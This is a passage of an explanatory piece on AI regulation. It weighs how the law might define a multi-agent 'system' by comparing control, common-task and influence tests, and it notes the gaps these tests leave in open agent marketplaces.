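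Lawmakers could narrow the definition by covering only agents. The Gradient Institute counts a system as an agent only if it plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. That excludes the email program. It also arguably excludes the components of Meyerson and colleagues' system, each of which answered a single question and then stopped, while an ordinary program did the repeating. A law with this definition might not cover that system, which is one of the clearest demonstrations of what small models can do together.

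Brundage thinks "system" has become too vague to be useful. OpenAI reported different results for its o3 model depending on how much computing it used per question, and later built the model into a research product called Deep Research. If the company released a version that used far more computing, he argues, there would be no real answer to whether it was the same system. A company, by contrast, has a legal identity and a mailing address. Regulating companies instead works when one company runs everything, but it divides a network with many owners into pieces that may each look harmless.

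Three tests would draw the line in different places.

| Test for belonging to the system | The firm's own instances | The translation agent it hires | An open marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: who can change or stop the agent? | Inside | Outside | One system per owner |
| Common task: does its output feed the same result? | Inside | Inside, for ten seconds | A new system for every job |
| Influence: can it affect the others? | Inside | Inside | One system containing everyone |

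The control test always identifies someone responsible, and who controls what is a familiar legal question. However, an operator could escape the test by hiring outside agents for the dangerous parts. The common-task test includes everything that contributed to the result, but the system it defines changes with every job. The influence test is useful for studying how failures spread but unworkable as a basis for legal duties.

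Legislators could combine the first two, using control to decide who has the duties and the common task to decide what they answer for. The security firm would then be responsible for whatever its system did on a job, including the work of agents it hired. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes a principle that would support this, which is that an agent should generally pass on only part of its own permissions when it delegates to an agent it has created. If the same applied to hired agents, an operator could not gain by hiring an agent to do something its own agents are not permitted to do.

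This would still cover the email program, but a broad definition of a system need not burden the program's maker if the requirements apply to few systems. A rule that applied only to systems that act without approval in a few listed areas and show dangerous abilities in tests would exempt nearly all ordinary software. The list would have to change as abilities changed, and a regulator would have to defend it against companies that wanted to be left out.

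On an open marketplace, the combined test works only when somebody sets the task. If agents with different owners happen to build on one another's results, nobody has chosen the job or hired the others, so nobody is responsible for the combined system. Osogami's limit on actions has the same gap. The remaining options are safeguards that apply to everyone in a market and defences that work against unidentified attackers.
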